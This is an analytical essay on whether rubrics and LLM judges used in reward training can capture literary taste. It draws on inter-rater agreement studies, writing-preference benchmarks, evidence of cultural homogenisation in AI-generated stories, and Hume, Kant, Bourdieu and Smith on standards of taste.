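kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.31 and ten judges, this comes to 0.82. Diederich and colleagues called their readers' disagreement disturbing, but ten of those readers would have made a respectable panel by this standard. A panel's average can be very stable even when its members disagree about a large share of the texts.

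Expertise still matters within this tradition. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) reviewed the research and concluded that novices may be poor judges, while "quasi-experts" may be a workable compromise. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grzes and colleagues, 2025) used 90 poems and treated where each was published as the true measure of its quality. The best set of lay judgments correlated with that measure at 0.38, while Claude 3 Opus reached 0.87. The model therefore matched the literary world's ranking much more closely than the lay readers did, although it may also have recognised some of the poems, as DeepSeek R1 recognised Orwell.

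### Why some experts agree more

*Art or Artifice?*, which applied Amabile's technique to fiction, found the strongest agreement between individual experts on whole stories. Three experts judged each of 48 stories on 14 yes-or-no tests. Their kappa on single tests averaged 0.41, and their total scores correlated at 0.69. Both figures compare individual judges, so they aren't inflated by averaging across a panel.

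The wider range of quality in *Art or Artifice?* can probably explain why its experts agreed more than the readers in *LiteraryTaste*. The stories by professionals passed 84.7% of the tests, while those by the three AI models, all from 2023 or earlier, passed between 9% and 30%. If experts agreed only on which stories were professional, and each independently passed a professional story on any given test with probability 0.85 and an AI story with probability 0.20, their kappa would still be about 0.34. Most of the agreement in *Art or Artifice?* could therefore reflect the gap between *New Yorker* writers and old chatbots, which is little guide to how experts would rank two good stories. The passages in *LiteraryTaste* varied in quality too, but very few of its pairs can have differed that much.

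How much a panel agrees also depends partly on how alike its members are. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* were professors of creative writing, literary agents and people who had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts degree, so many of them had probably learned similar standards. Diederich and colleagues chose readers from six fields to bring out their differences, and Chung and colleagues sought people with varied reading experience.

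The two groups also answered different questions. The freelance workers said which passage they preferred, while the experts said whether a story met a standard. Two readers who agree that a sentence is well made may still disagree about whether they want to read more like it.

The effect of length on agreement is harder to assess. The stories in *Art or Artifice?* averaged 1,400 words, while a 150-word extract contains almost no plot, so its readers have less to judge by. But a longer text also gives readers more to disagree about, and none of these studies varied length alone.

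Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, found high agreement among professional writers, but mostly about which expressions were unremarkable. They asked 26 writers to mark individual expressions in 400-word passages as novel or not, and as fitting their context or not. Agreement was 0.78 on novelty and 0.72 on fit. They used a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, because the writers called only 7% of expressions novel and ordinary kappa is unreliable with such rare labels. Two people who each marked a random 7% of the expressions would score 0.74 on this version, so the novelty figure is little evidence that the writers admired the same expressions.

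### Technique and taste

Agreement may also depend on which quality people are judging. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to compare AI-made work and to score it on how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. The benchmark's five domains are landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos, so the results apply to fiction only by analogy.

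The professionals agreed more about whether work followed the prompt than about how good it looked. They also largely agreed about clear faults such as illegible text. Once the work was competent, their choices depended more on personal preference. Kendall's W measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, and five people ranking at random would average 0.2. For landing pages, agreement fell from 0.48 at the first-ideas stage to 0.33 at the final-changes stage, by which point all the models were producing acceptable pages. For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 to 0.55 as the professionals turned to details they could check, such as typography.

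The same pattern may hold in prose, since readers of the Korean essays disagreed about creative content and natural phrasing. In a rubric for fiction, criteria for technique need care as well as criteria for style, because technique is harder to separate from taste in fiction than in web design. A sentence fragment can be a mistake or a deliberate effect, so the majority's dislike of fragments in *LiteraryTaste* could be a judgment about technique or about taste.

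### Telling taste from noise

Hopkins and colleagues interpret disagreement about appearance as real differences in taste rather than measurement error. They may well be right, but low agreement alone can't establish it, because people who answer a vague question carelessly will also disagree.

Why readers disagree matters for training. Averaging more judgments per text will remove disagreement caused by random slips. But if readers like different things, the average score may suit none of them, like the tie between the spare and ornate stories that neither editor would have accepted.

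The most direct way to separate taste from noise is to have the same reader grade the same texts twice. Suppose a grade is the sum of three independent parts: the text's shared merit, the reader's own taste, and noise that changes from one occasion to the next, and that every reader's grades contain these parts in the same proportions. The correlation between two readers' grades then equals the share of the variation that comes from shared merit. The correlation between one reader's first and second grades equals the share that comes from shared merit and taste together. Subtracting the first correlation from the second gives the share that comes from taste.

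Diederich and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between readers, but they counted random error and individual preference together, so the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement was taste. If a reader who graded the same essays twice gave grades that correlated at 0.80, taste would account for 49% of the variation and noise for 20%. If the correlation were 0.40, taste would account for only 9% and noise for 60%. Their five schools of readers do show that some of the disagreement was taste, because random errors would not form shared patterns across readers.

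*LiteraryTaste* has no repeat judgments, but they would be easy to add. Researchers could invite the 60 readers back after a few weeks to judge some of their old pairs again, mixed in with new ones and with left and right swapped. If readers repeated 90% of their choices while matching one another only 57% of the time, most of the disagreement would come from differences in taste. The repeat rate would also limit how accurately anyone's choices could be predicted. A reader who repeated only 62% of choices could be predicted with at most about 75% accuracy, so a low rate would cast further doubt on the 75.8% figure.

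Because three people judged each set of passages, researchers could also use the existing data to test a model fitted to one reader on held-out choices by the other two. If it predicted its own reader's held-out choices clearly better than theirs, it would have learned something stable and specific to that reader.

Neither check is perfect. Readers may remember their first answers, and a twist that surprised them the first time won't surprise them again. Some stable habits have little to do with literary taste. A reader who always picks the longer passage will be consistent, and a model could learn to predict those choices without learning anything about what the reader enjoys reading.

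## Do standards of good writing change with genre and culture?

Readers also apply different standards to different kinds of writing. The same person can want suspense from a thriller and none from a bedtime story. Both have to meet the same demands under a single list of criteria, such as the one Motwani and colleagues use for all their fiction prompts.

### Three criteria and three genres

Narrative tension, "show, don't tell" and avoidance of cliché appear in some form in current rubrics, largely through the influence of creative-writing courses. These standards suit the modern literary short story but work less well for a folk tale, a genre romance or a lyric poem.

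The folklorist Vladimir Propp argued in 1928 that Russian folk tales draw on a limited stock of events in a fixed order. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) reproduces one of his summaries, in which a dragon kidnaps a tsar's three daughters and three heroes fight it three times, free the daughters and collect a reward. On a creative-writing rubric, a tale like this does well on tension because the dragon is a threat and the stakes are clear, though most listeners know how it ends. It does badly on "show, don't tell" because tellers often just state that a king was wise or a sister jealous. It fails on cliché almost by definition, because familiar events like the three battles and the reward help make it a folk tale. Children who ask to hear the story again probably want the same ending.

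Readers of genre romance expect the couple to end up together, and the tension they want is about how the lovers get there. A judge that looks for uncertainty about the outcome will favour stories that go against this expectation. Readers also often choose romances by a familiar set-up, such as enemies who fall in love, so a penalty for stock plots would mark a story down for something they wanted. A penalty for stock phrases would still be useful, because someone who loves that set-up may be tired of hearts that skip a beat. The word "cliché" covers both stock plots and stock phrases, and a rubric for romance should separate them.

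The tension criterion often doesn't apply to lyric poetry. *CLIN* (Modarres, Tourajmehr et al., 2026) includes a one-sentence Persian text that calls someone's memory "the flag of peace" in a riot of thoughts. The text contains no events, so any score for tension would be arbitrary. "Show, don't tell" fits better because the text turns a feeling into an image, but plenty of good poems say directly what the speaker feels. Even avoiding cliché is not a goal of all poetry. According to *Which India Survives Translation?* (Rathore, 2026), classical Tamil Sangam poetry (roughly 300 BCE to 300 CE) follows a codified division between *akam* (interior poems about love) and *puram* (exterior, heroic poems). A poet working within such a code may show skill by using a convention well.

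These mismatches don't always distort training. If all eight romances in a group end happily and lose the same points for it, the group average falls by the same amount and the loss cancels out. But suppose tension has a weight of 0.3, and seven of the romances score 5 on it while the eighth breaks with the genre by parting the lovers for good and scores 8. If the stories score the same on everything else, the eighth gets a reward 0.9 higher than the rest. That puts it about 0.79 above the group average and each of the others about 0.11 below, so training pushes the model towards a kind of romance that many romance readers don't want.

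Writing a new rubric for each request, as Zhao and colleagues do, could avoid this, provided the model writing them understands what readers want from each genre. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) also favour separate measures of individual narrative attributes over a single benchmark of narrative quality.

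### Plots that don't need a conflict

Rubrics that reward tension usually assume a story needs a conflict, or at least something at stake. Google DeepMind made similar assumptions in Fabula, an app that plans and drafts fiction using ideas from screenwriting manuals. In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that many standard plot structures are characteristically Western. One alternative they mention is *kishōtenketsu*, a four-part form they describe as prevalent in Chinese, Japanese or Korean storytelling. Its parts introduce a situation, develop it, turn to something unexpected and bring everything together.

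The story about the late mother's house could take this shape. A man starts to clear the rooms. He works through the kitchen, drawer by drawer. In the third part, a girl down the street is learning to ride a bicycle. In the fourth, he finds a bicycle bell in a drawer and takes it out to her. Nobody opposes him and he has little to lose, so a judge looking for conflict or stakes would mark the story down. It might lose more points for plot coherence, because nothing in the first two parts leads to the girl. (The form doesn't rule out conflict, and a four-part story can easily have a fight in it.)

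One expert told Mirowski and colleagues that Aristotle's *Poetics* stresses causality, while the *Nāṭyaśāstra*, an ancient Sanskrit treatise on drama, approaches plot much more through emotion. Under the second approach, a scene could belong in a play for the feeling it adds, even if it causes nothing. The expert also thought that the American market expects more minimal prose than the South Asian one. If so, an editor's choice between the spare story and the ornate one depends partly on where the editor hopes to sell it.

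Tastes also differ within a country. The expert added that storytelling varies within Europe and America too. Indian tradition includes the love poems and heroic poems of the Sangam, as well as the Pabuji epic of Rajasthan, which features vows and the protection of cattle. A playwright in the same study objected to Fabula for reasons unrelated to nationality. Fabula plans what the audience should feel, while the playwright wanted plays open to as many interpretations as possible.

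China's micro-dramas, which are very short video serials, show how taste can divide within one country. More than 90% of the roughly 430,000 released in the first eight months of 2026 were AI productions, according to the regulator's figures cited in *Is Half of China's AI Making Slop?* (Qian, 2026). They are very popular, yet Chinese media and public figures routinely call them braindead and shoddy. A developer building a rubric for "Chinese taste" would have to decide whether to base it on the viewers' judgments or the critics'.

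Fabula's designers tried to keep only narrative elements common to most cultures. But they cite Nick Lowe's *The Classical Plot and the Invention of the Western Narrative* for these elements, which may therefore be less universal than the designers hoped. They expect to need separate planners for some traditions.

### A benchmark in English and Chinese

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether judges and reward models can recognise the better of two texts when neither has obvious faults. Twenty language models responded to prompts in 51 categories, from martial-arts fiction to product manuals. An automated filter removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers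 then assembled 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in which one text had scored higher.

The pairs are described as matched for length, but the match is loose. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of that gap (the medians are about 960 and 790), but length could still have helped some judges pick the preferred text.

The 14 LLM judges picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, and the seven reward models 58.2%. Ying and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can't reliably assess creative quality, but an average near 50% can also result when some judges agree with the annotators and others consistently disagree. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro matched the annotators on 68.7% of the English pairs. OpenAI's o3 matched them on only 42.0% of the Chinese pairs, and random guessing would almost never score that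 low over 600 pairs.

The results also vary widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators 80.0% of the time on English poetry but only 34.8% on English scripts, and o3's agreement fell from 72.0% to 21.7%.

| Genre | Judges above 50%, English | Judges above 50%, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional writing | 12 | 0 |
| Fiction | 9 | 14 |
| Internet humour | 6 | 2 |
| Poetry | 13 | 10 |
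| Scripts | 1 | 13 |

Ying and colleagues report no consistent differences between Chinese and English, but there are some within genres. Every judge did worse on promotional writing in Chinese than in English, and all but one did better on fiction in Chinese. The result for Chinese promotional writing is hard to attribute to chance, because the percentages imply more than 100 pairs. The poetry and script results are much less reliable, because their percentages fit only about 11 Chinese pairs and 25 or fewer English pairs in each genre. Different people scored the two languages, so the differences could also reflect those two small panels rather than Chinese and English readers in general.

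The reward models' average also calls for some caution. Two unrelated models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One small model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did far better than the rest, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before giving a score, and Ying and colleagues suggest that judging creative work may require this. But two other reward models that write out their reasoning first scored between 50% and 63%, and the judges built for reasoning did no better than the others.

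A larger problem for studying taste is that the benchmark removes much of the disagreement in advance. The annotators trained for eight hours on a shared rubric, which included discussing as a group their disagreements over 50 practice examples. The benchmark then kept a pair only if at least two of the three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least a point. A separate bilingual team checked a sample to make sure the standards were the same in both languages. The Chinese prompts did follow Mandarin conventions, but this process would have made a real difference between Chinese and English readers hard to detect.

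The shared rubric also favors familiar conventions. Narratives should have a climax, fiction should "show" rather than "tell", and scripts should have stage directions, with possible credit for props and sound effects. A judge that preferred bare dialogue would lose accuracy on scripts, even though many playwrights would share that preference. Accuracy on this benchmark therefore measures how closely a model's taste matches a trained panel's.

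Newer judges have done only slightly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, showed judges 526 of the pairs, each in both orders. GPT-4o-mini scored 51%, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.1 scored 58% or 59%, and Qwen3-32B scored 64% with reasoning on and 62% with it off. A rubric raised GPT-5.2 (one of Motwani and colleagues' judges) from 52.7% to 57.2% but left these five unchanged or slightly worse. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and may well do better.

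### The same plot for 236 countries

If developers use one standard everywhere, stories for different cultures could come out very similar. There is evidence that these stories are similar, but most of it comes from older models, and several of the studies measured something narrower than plot.

Rettberg and Wigers asked gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries (11,800 stories), using the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" with the nationality changed for each country. In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful city job, returns to her small hometown, organises a community event that revives the place, and decides to stay. In a story for Ghana, a festival teaches bored young people the traditional dances. Norwegian heroines meet forest spirits and then often organise the village. Some Indian protagonists leave home for an education, but many of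 them come back. Across the stories, romance is almost absent and conflicts are minor.

The researchers measured word frequencies across all the stories but identified the plot by closely reading stories from selected countries, so the claim that it holds across all 236 is partly an extrapolation. The prompt may also have contributed to the plot. Someone who asks for "a Ghanaian story" seems to want a story about being Ghanaian, and heritage is an obvious subject for one. A request for a story about two sisters in Accra might have produced a different plot.

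Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) used a more systematic method in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*. They had five models write English-language children's stories on 125 topics for 193 nationalities, and trained a classifier to identify each story's nationality. On stories by GPT-4o mini, the classifier scored 0.968 out of 1. When the researchers hid the 11% of words most closely tied to each nationality, such as names, foods and sports, it did no better than guessing. For the other models, they had to hide between 9% and 17% of words to get the same result.

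They found that a small share of the vocabulary carries most of the information that identifies a story's country. They infer that the rest is a shared template, and some of the repeated phrases are suggestive. For example, "there lived a young boy named", followed by a local name, appeared for all 193 nationalities. But they trained the classifier on complete stories, so it had probably learned to rely on names rather than subtler differences. Training a new classifier on stories with the identifying words hidden would better test whether other differences remain.

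Their second measurement is the overlap in four-word sequences. With the national words hidden, GPT-4o mini's stories for different countries overlapped 83% as much as its stories for the same country. This is fairly good evidence that nationality changes little else in the wording. But the overlap itself was only about 2%, so these stories are far from copies of one another. Overlap in wording is also a poor measure of similarity in plot, since two stories can have the same plot and no sentences in common.

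For a study of Indian oral traditions, Rathore had Claude Sonnet and Gemini write 54 short pieces in the manner of the Pabuji epic, Sangam poetry or Bengali folk tales. Rathore turned these and authentic passages, all in English translation, into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measured their similarity. For both models and all three traditions, the pieces were on average more similar to the tradition they were meant to imitate (0.55 to 0.66) than to the other two (0.41 to 0.56).

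Rathore nevertheless infers partial homogenisation, because each model's pieces for different traditions were also quite similar to one another (0.52 to 0.66). That inference is weak without an equivalent figure for the authentic texts, which might be about as similar. Rathore also found that prompts in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali produced pieces further from the authentic texts than English prompts did. But the embedding model was trained mostly on English and compared the pieces with English translations, so the difference may be due more to the measurement than to the stories, as Rathore acknowledges.

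AI can also change what people write themselves. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some of them received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. According to Rathore's summary, the similarity between the Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with AI, and the Indians' writing moved towards the Americans' much more than the reverse. The asymmetry matters because two groups that accept the same suggestions would become more alike anyway. The experiment is the best evidence here that AI causes a change in style, but it covers only short factual pieces and one assistant. Agarwal and colleagues go further, interpreting the change in colonial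 terms and warning of cultural imperialism.

### What carries across languages

Some judgements seem to carry over between languages. Ying and colleagues' best reward model did well in both English and Chinese, although the shared rubric must have helped. In the Persian study, five people and seven LLM judges rated 200 short texts on the same qualities. On the human-written texts, the average correlation between the judges' scores and people's was 0.40 for originality, 0.35 for elaboration, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. A developer might therefore put some trust in an LLM judge's originality scores for Persian texts, but hardly any in its attractiveness scores as a guide to whether Persian readers would like them. Modarres and colleagues would need to run the same test in English to show that the language is responsible for the weak agreement. The human raters may also have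 disagreed with one another about attractiveness, in which case no judge could have matched them closely.

Mistakes about a culture are easier to agree on, at least for people who live in it. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recruited 108 annotators from 71 regions of India to check 540 AI stories about Indian life. They found at least one misrepresentation in 88% of the stories. Many such errors can be checked. In an earlier part of the study, for example, a participant noticed that a story served khakhra, a ready-to-eat Gujarati snack, as a freshly cooked breakfast. The study also counts clichés and oversimplification, which are closer to matters of taste. A rubric could include a criterion for cultural accuracy without taking a view on plot or style, but its judge would need detailed knowledge of the culture.

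### Training data or reward

Rettberg and Wigers attribute the homecoming plot to training data they believe is largely American, with Hallmark films and self-published novels as likely sources, but they didn't test this. Bhagat and colleagues turned the errors in the Indian stories into factual questions, and the models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The models could often answer correctly about facts they had got wrong in a story, which is some evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main problem.

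The other possible cause of the homecoming plot is reward. Rubrics like Motwani and colleagues' are an unlikely source, because they reward tension and these stories have very little. A reward for being agreeable and inoffensive is more plausible. One writer who tried Fabula complained that it wouldn't make a mother evil. Another wanted a sassy older woman from Central Asia, kept getting a bland one, and suspected that Fabula was avoiding offence. Published fiction has many evil mothers, so training data alone doesn't explain this very well.

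*A New Kind Of Creative Poverty* (Wang, 2026) also emphasizes reward. Wang, a writer who covers China and Silicon Valley, likens the training of language models to the simplified-Chinese internet, which "ran on reward and punishment". The analogy can suggest a cause but can't establish one. Rubrics could easily miss what Wang reads Joan Didion for, "the record of a mind at work on its own chaos". A judge looking for coherence and controlled prose might count some of that chaos as a fault.

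Reward training may narrow a model's writing in any language. To separate its effect from that of the training data, researchers could give a model the same story openings before and after reward training. If the homecoming plot were already common before it, the training data would be the more likely source. Outsiders can't run this test on gpt-4o-mini because OpenAI hasn't released the earlier version, but they could run it on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models Bhatt and colleagues used, which Meta has published both with and without its chatbot training.

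## Is there one standard of taste that a rubric should state?

There could be a correct standard of taste even if readers disagree widely. People disagree about medicine too, and some of them are wrong. If fiction is similar, a developer could find the readers who judge best, write a rubric that follows their judgments, and discount those of other readers. David Hume and Immanuel Kant wrote the two classic discussions of whether such readers exist, and neither offers much support for a single scoring rule.

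### Hume's true judges

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume thinks the view that all tastes are equal is believable only when the works being compared are close in quality. Nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, level with Milton. The view he is answering holds that a feeling of pleasure refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be mistaken.

Hume thinks the rules of good writing are generalisations about what has pleased readers in many countries and periods, so experience can correct them. The Italian poet Ariosto constantly interrupts his own stories, yet he pleases readers. Hume attributes this to Ariosto's other strengths, but adds that if readers turned out to enjoy the supposed faults, they wouldn't be faults and the critics' rule would be wrong. By the same reasoning, a criterion that penalises incoherent plots is a hypothesis about what readers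 enjoy.

Some readers' judgments are better evidence of a work's quality than others'. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume thinks beauty is a feeling, not a property of the wine or the poem, but that the wine and the poem do have qualities that cause the feeling, and some people are better at noticing them. For Hume, a true judge has good sense, this delicacy of perception, practice in the art, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice, and the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

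True judges are rare, so Hume also relies on the test of time. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Paris and London in Hume's day.

Critics have long complained that this is circular, because it defines the best works as those that true judges endorse, and true judges as those who endorse the best works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains that the five marks of a true judge avoid the circle but start a regress, because someone has to decide whether a given critic is delicate or practised enough. xAI's advert for prize-winning writers has the same problem, because the juries that award the prizes also need taste.

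Hume's own verdicts suggest that a practised critic can be confident and wrong. He thought Bunyan as obviously inferior to Addison as Ogilby was to Milton, but *The Pilgrim's Progress* has lasted much better than Addison's essays. He also dismissed the Quran as "wild and absurd" in the same essay in which he asked critics to clear their minds of prejudice. The test of time is too slow to help with a story that a model has just written.

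Hume thinks even good judges will disagree about some things. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers "conciseness and energy" and another prefers rich, copious expression. The two editors who weighed the spare story against the ornate one differed in almost exactly this way. Hume calls such preferences innocent and says there is no standard for deciding between them, though he also thinks a critic who approves of only one style is making an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars interpret Hume's true judges as ideal critics who would never disagree. That interpretation fits badly with this passage, and developers have no ideal critics to hire.

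Hume also noticed that people can seem to agree when they only share a vocabulary. Everyone praises elegance and condemns affectation because praise and blame are part of what those words mean, but critics stop agreeing when they turn to particular poems. Motwani and colleagues' rubric asks for real emotion without sentimentality. "Sentimentality" already means excessive or false emotion, so nearly everyone can accept that criterion and still disagree about which stories violate it.

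### Kant on demanding agreement

Kant argues in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790) that someone who calls a wine pleasant will accept the correction "pleasant to me", but that it would be laughable to call a poem "beautiful for me". Someone who calls a poem beautiful demands that everyone else agree, and finds fault with the taste of those who don't. This isn't a prediction, since the speaker may know that others will disagree. Kant thinks the demand is legitimate when the pleasure depends on no private interest in the thing and comes from the interplay of imagination and understanding, which all people share.

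But no one can back the demand with a proof. Kant imagines a poet who reads him a poem he doesn't like, then cites famous critics to show that it obeys all the rules. Kant says he would stop his ears, and would sooner conclude that the rules are false, or don't apply here, than judge the poem by them. A hundred admirers couldn't prove the poem beautiful either. Similarly, he would have to taste a dish before judging it, even if he knew he liked every ingredient.

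The weighted average in rubric training resembles that list of ingredients, because both are used to infer the merit of the whole from its parts. On Kant's view, no such inference can establish that a text is beautiful. He says that finding this tulip beautiful is a judgement of taste, while concluding that all tulips are beautiful is a generalisation from many such judgements. Someone can apply the generalisation to a tulip without looking at it. Similarly, a rubric criterion is a generalisation applied to a story that may not have been enjoyed by anyone yet.

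Hume is more optimistic about rules. He thinks if you show a bad critic an accepted principle, illustrate it with examples the critic already admires, and apply it to the disputed case, the critic must admit to lacking delicacy. But the argument works only on someone who already accepts the principle from their own reading, and a lover of fables has no reason to accept "show, don't tell."

A developer could reply that training only requires predicting which stories people will like, not proving that they are beautiful. Kant leaves room for this when he describes a host who knows how to please all his guests, using rules that hold in general but not always. A rubric could work like the host's rules, and experiments can test how well its criteria predict readers' choices. But the host has no right to tell a guest who dislikes the soup that the guest is wrong, and a developer who defends a rubric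 as a prediction can't also claim that it states what everyone ought to admire.

Kant sees that his position looks contradictory. If judgements of beauty rested on definite concepts, critics could settle disputes by proof, but if they rested on no concept at all, there would be nothing to dispute. His solution is that they rest on an indeterminate concept, from which nothing can be proved. Many readers will find this harder to understand than the original problem. Hannah Arendt's reading of Kant, which Nguyen (2026) discusses in *Why We Like Things*, is more practical. On this reading, people who give reasons for their taste are trying to win the agreement of others, who remain free to refuse. Reward training has no equivalent of that freedom, because the algorithm adjusts the writing model whether or not the reason behind a criterion is good.

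### Taste as class, and value as use

In *Distinction*, Bourdieu (1984) argues that the detached pleasure Kant describes belongs to a particular social class, and that people's judgments of taste also classify the people who make them. His surveys found that preferences in literature, painting and music were closely linked to education and, to a lesser extent, to social origin. By his account, well-off, educated people learn to attend to form more than to subject. Working-class audiences want to become involved with the characters, dislike experiments that keep them at a distance, and often judge a work by moral standards. Motwani and colleagues' rubric fits the educated audience's taste in marking a story down for stating its moral, though its criteria of believable characters and real emotion would suit working-class audiences well.

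Bourdieu's data came from France in the 1960s and 1970s, as Weininger (2009) points out, and class may divide readers differently elsewhere. The larger problem is that the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether it is good, just as the link between education and knowing algebra doesn't count against algebra. What Bourdieu calls class training could partly be what Hume calls practice. Still, Bourdieu's findings should make developers suspicious when their idea of good writing matches what their own schools taught them.

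Nguyen finds Bourdieu "oppressively jaded" and fairly objects that not all taste is a bid for status, citing a fondness for cardamom pastries that came from living with a girlfriend who grew up speaking Swedish at home. But Nguyen also gives a strong example of Bourdieu's argument, describing a startup where colleagues trusted the senior designers, who dressed in Issey Miyake, as much for their taste as for their work ethic.

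Barbara Herrnstein Smith (1983) makes a different argument against a fixed standard. She holds that literary value is contingent, meaning that it depends on who is using a work and for what. The critic Northrop Frye had written that any critic will find Milton more rewarding than Richard Blackmore, a largely forgotten poet. Smith answers that this depends on what the critic is doing. Blackmore would be just as rewarding for a critic studying how eighteenth-century England separated canonical works from the rest.

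In an extract that Morrissey (2005) reprints in *Debating the Canon*, Smith also compares cultural history to the way species evolve and survive. This comparison weakens the test of time as a measure of merit, because a species survives by fitting its environment, and Homer's environment has long included schools that teach Homer.

The Blackmore example proves less than it seems to, because Smith has changed the critic's purpose. Frye was presumably thinking of critics who study poems for their qualities as poems. Contingent value also needn't be arbitrary. For a given purpose, such as keeping a four-year-old listening until bedtime, some stories clearly work better than others. Charles Altieri, in the same issue of *Critical Inquiry*, objected that sceptics about the canon explain too much by power and vanity. He argued that people also want to give their lives a meaning they can answer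 for, and that a full account of what canons do has to include that motive. That motive is a good reason to have canons, but it doesn't show that there should be only one.

### Can two readers disagree without either being wrong?

Kölbel (2004), in *Faultless Disagreement*, calls a disagreement faultless when one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither is at fault. The two editors might disagree in this way about whether the spare story about the late mother's house is better than the ornate one. Kölbel thinks the intuition that such cases exist is strongest in matters of taste.

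The main objection to the idea that two people can disagree without either being at fault is a short proof that this is impossible. The proof assumes that anyone who believes something untrue has made a mistake. The first editor believes the spare story is better and the second believes it isn't, so one of them believes something untrue and is therefore at fault.

Relativists reply that a story is better or worse only relative to a standard of taste, so each editor can be right by their own standard. But they have to explain what the editors disagree about, since a story can be better by one standard and worse by another without contradiction. Hu (2020) instead argues in *The Epistemic Account of Faultless Disagreement* that one party may well have a false belief, but neither formed their belief irresponsibly. This keeps the disagreement real, but it weakens "faultless" to mean little more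 than "reasonable".

Which side of this debate is right may not matter much to someone choosing weights. If each editor is right by their own standard, a single set of weights will misrepresent at least one of them. If one is wrong but nobody can show which, the developer has no better claim to the truth than either editor. The proof shows at most that somebody is mistaken, and the developer would need to know who to write a single correct rubric. Many disagreements do contain an ordinary error, though. A reader who skimmed the story and missed that the narrator was lying has made a mistake on any of these theories.

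### The practical case for one rubric

Even without a single true standard of taste, a developer might want a single rubric to set a minimum standard of competence. A story that ignores the request or gets its main character's name wrong will annoy nearly everyone. Opponents can cite Ariosto's interruptions, or a narrator who gets names wrong on purpose, so even a minimum standard needs a judge who can recognise an intended effect. These exceptions are uncommon enough that the argument still seems sound, but it supports only a few criteria, such as keeping names consistent, and doesn't justify a preference for unexplained themes.

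Consistency is another reason for a single standard, though a weaker one than in schools, where two pupils in the same class have a right to be judged alike. When a model writes eight stories for one prompt, the developer wants consistent scores only because erratic ones make training less efficient. A judge could be perfectly consistent within each genre while using different criteria for romances and fables.

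The argument from openness is better, and Smith supplies part of it. Smith writes that critics who avoid stating their evaluations ratify the existing authorities by default. Leaving out the rubric similarly keeps in place the taste of whoever supplied the training data. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told Nguyen that language models already incorporate judgements of taste "in a direct and infrastructural way". Motwani and colleagues printed their rubric, so outsiders have definite criteria to criticise. But a developer could just as easily publish five rubrics as one. Publication also reveals only the written criteria, which a judge may not follow.

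A rubric might also protect against writing that pleases only at first glance. Hume describes a "florid and superficial" beauty that delights readers at first but soon bores them. *Taste Is Human* (Warner, 2026) gives a recent example, a story that won a *Granta*-sponsored contest and that Warner considers almost certainly AI-generated. He calls the story bad, with a "sheen of surface-level lyricism", and guesses that the judges had too many entries and fell back on a general idea of what a prize-winning story looks like.

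Warner's further claim, that the judges have no taste at all, rests mainly on their choice of a story he dislikes, so it is circular in the same way as Hume's theory. His guess that they read in haste is more plausible, and a rubric could require a hurried judge to check whether the lyrical sentences mean anything. But he thinks rubrics cause the same problem for writers, since students who write to one produce "a kind of simulation of a school essay". Chris Monks, his successor as editor of the McSweeney's humour website, told him that 15% to 20% of submissions come from people clearly imitating a McSweeney's piece, and that the results feel forced. Hume's remedy for superficial beauty is to read the work again, which a developer could copy by asking readers for a second verdict a week later.

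### Authority and scale

Whoever writes the rubric has authority over other people's reading, and that isn't always objectionable. When Warner ran the McSweeney's site, he accepted pieces if he found them funny and rejected them if he didn't. He was open about relying on his own taste, and rejected writers could go elsewhere. Gordon Lish, the fiction editor who made Raymond Carver famous, was much more intrusive, though he was still only one editor among many. Nguyen cites an account of Lish cutting most of Carver's stories to half their intended length, and the critic Sven Birkerts complained that nearly all of Lish's followers wrote in the same slight, fragmented way.

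If half of a country's teachers favour spare prose and half favour ornate prose, pupils still meet several teachers, and the country produces both kinds of writer. But if a developer uses one teacher's rubric to train a model with a vast readership, nothing balances that teacher's preferences. A rubric that was harmless in a classroom can then skew a large share of the fiction people read towards that teacher's taste.

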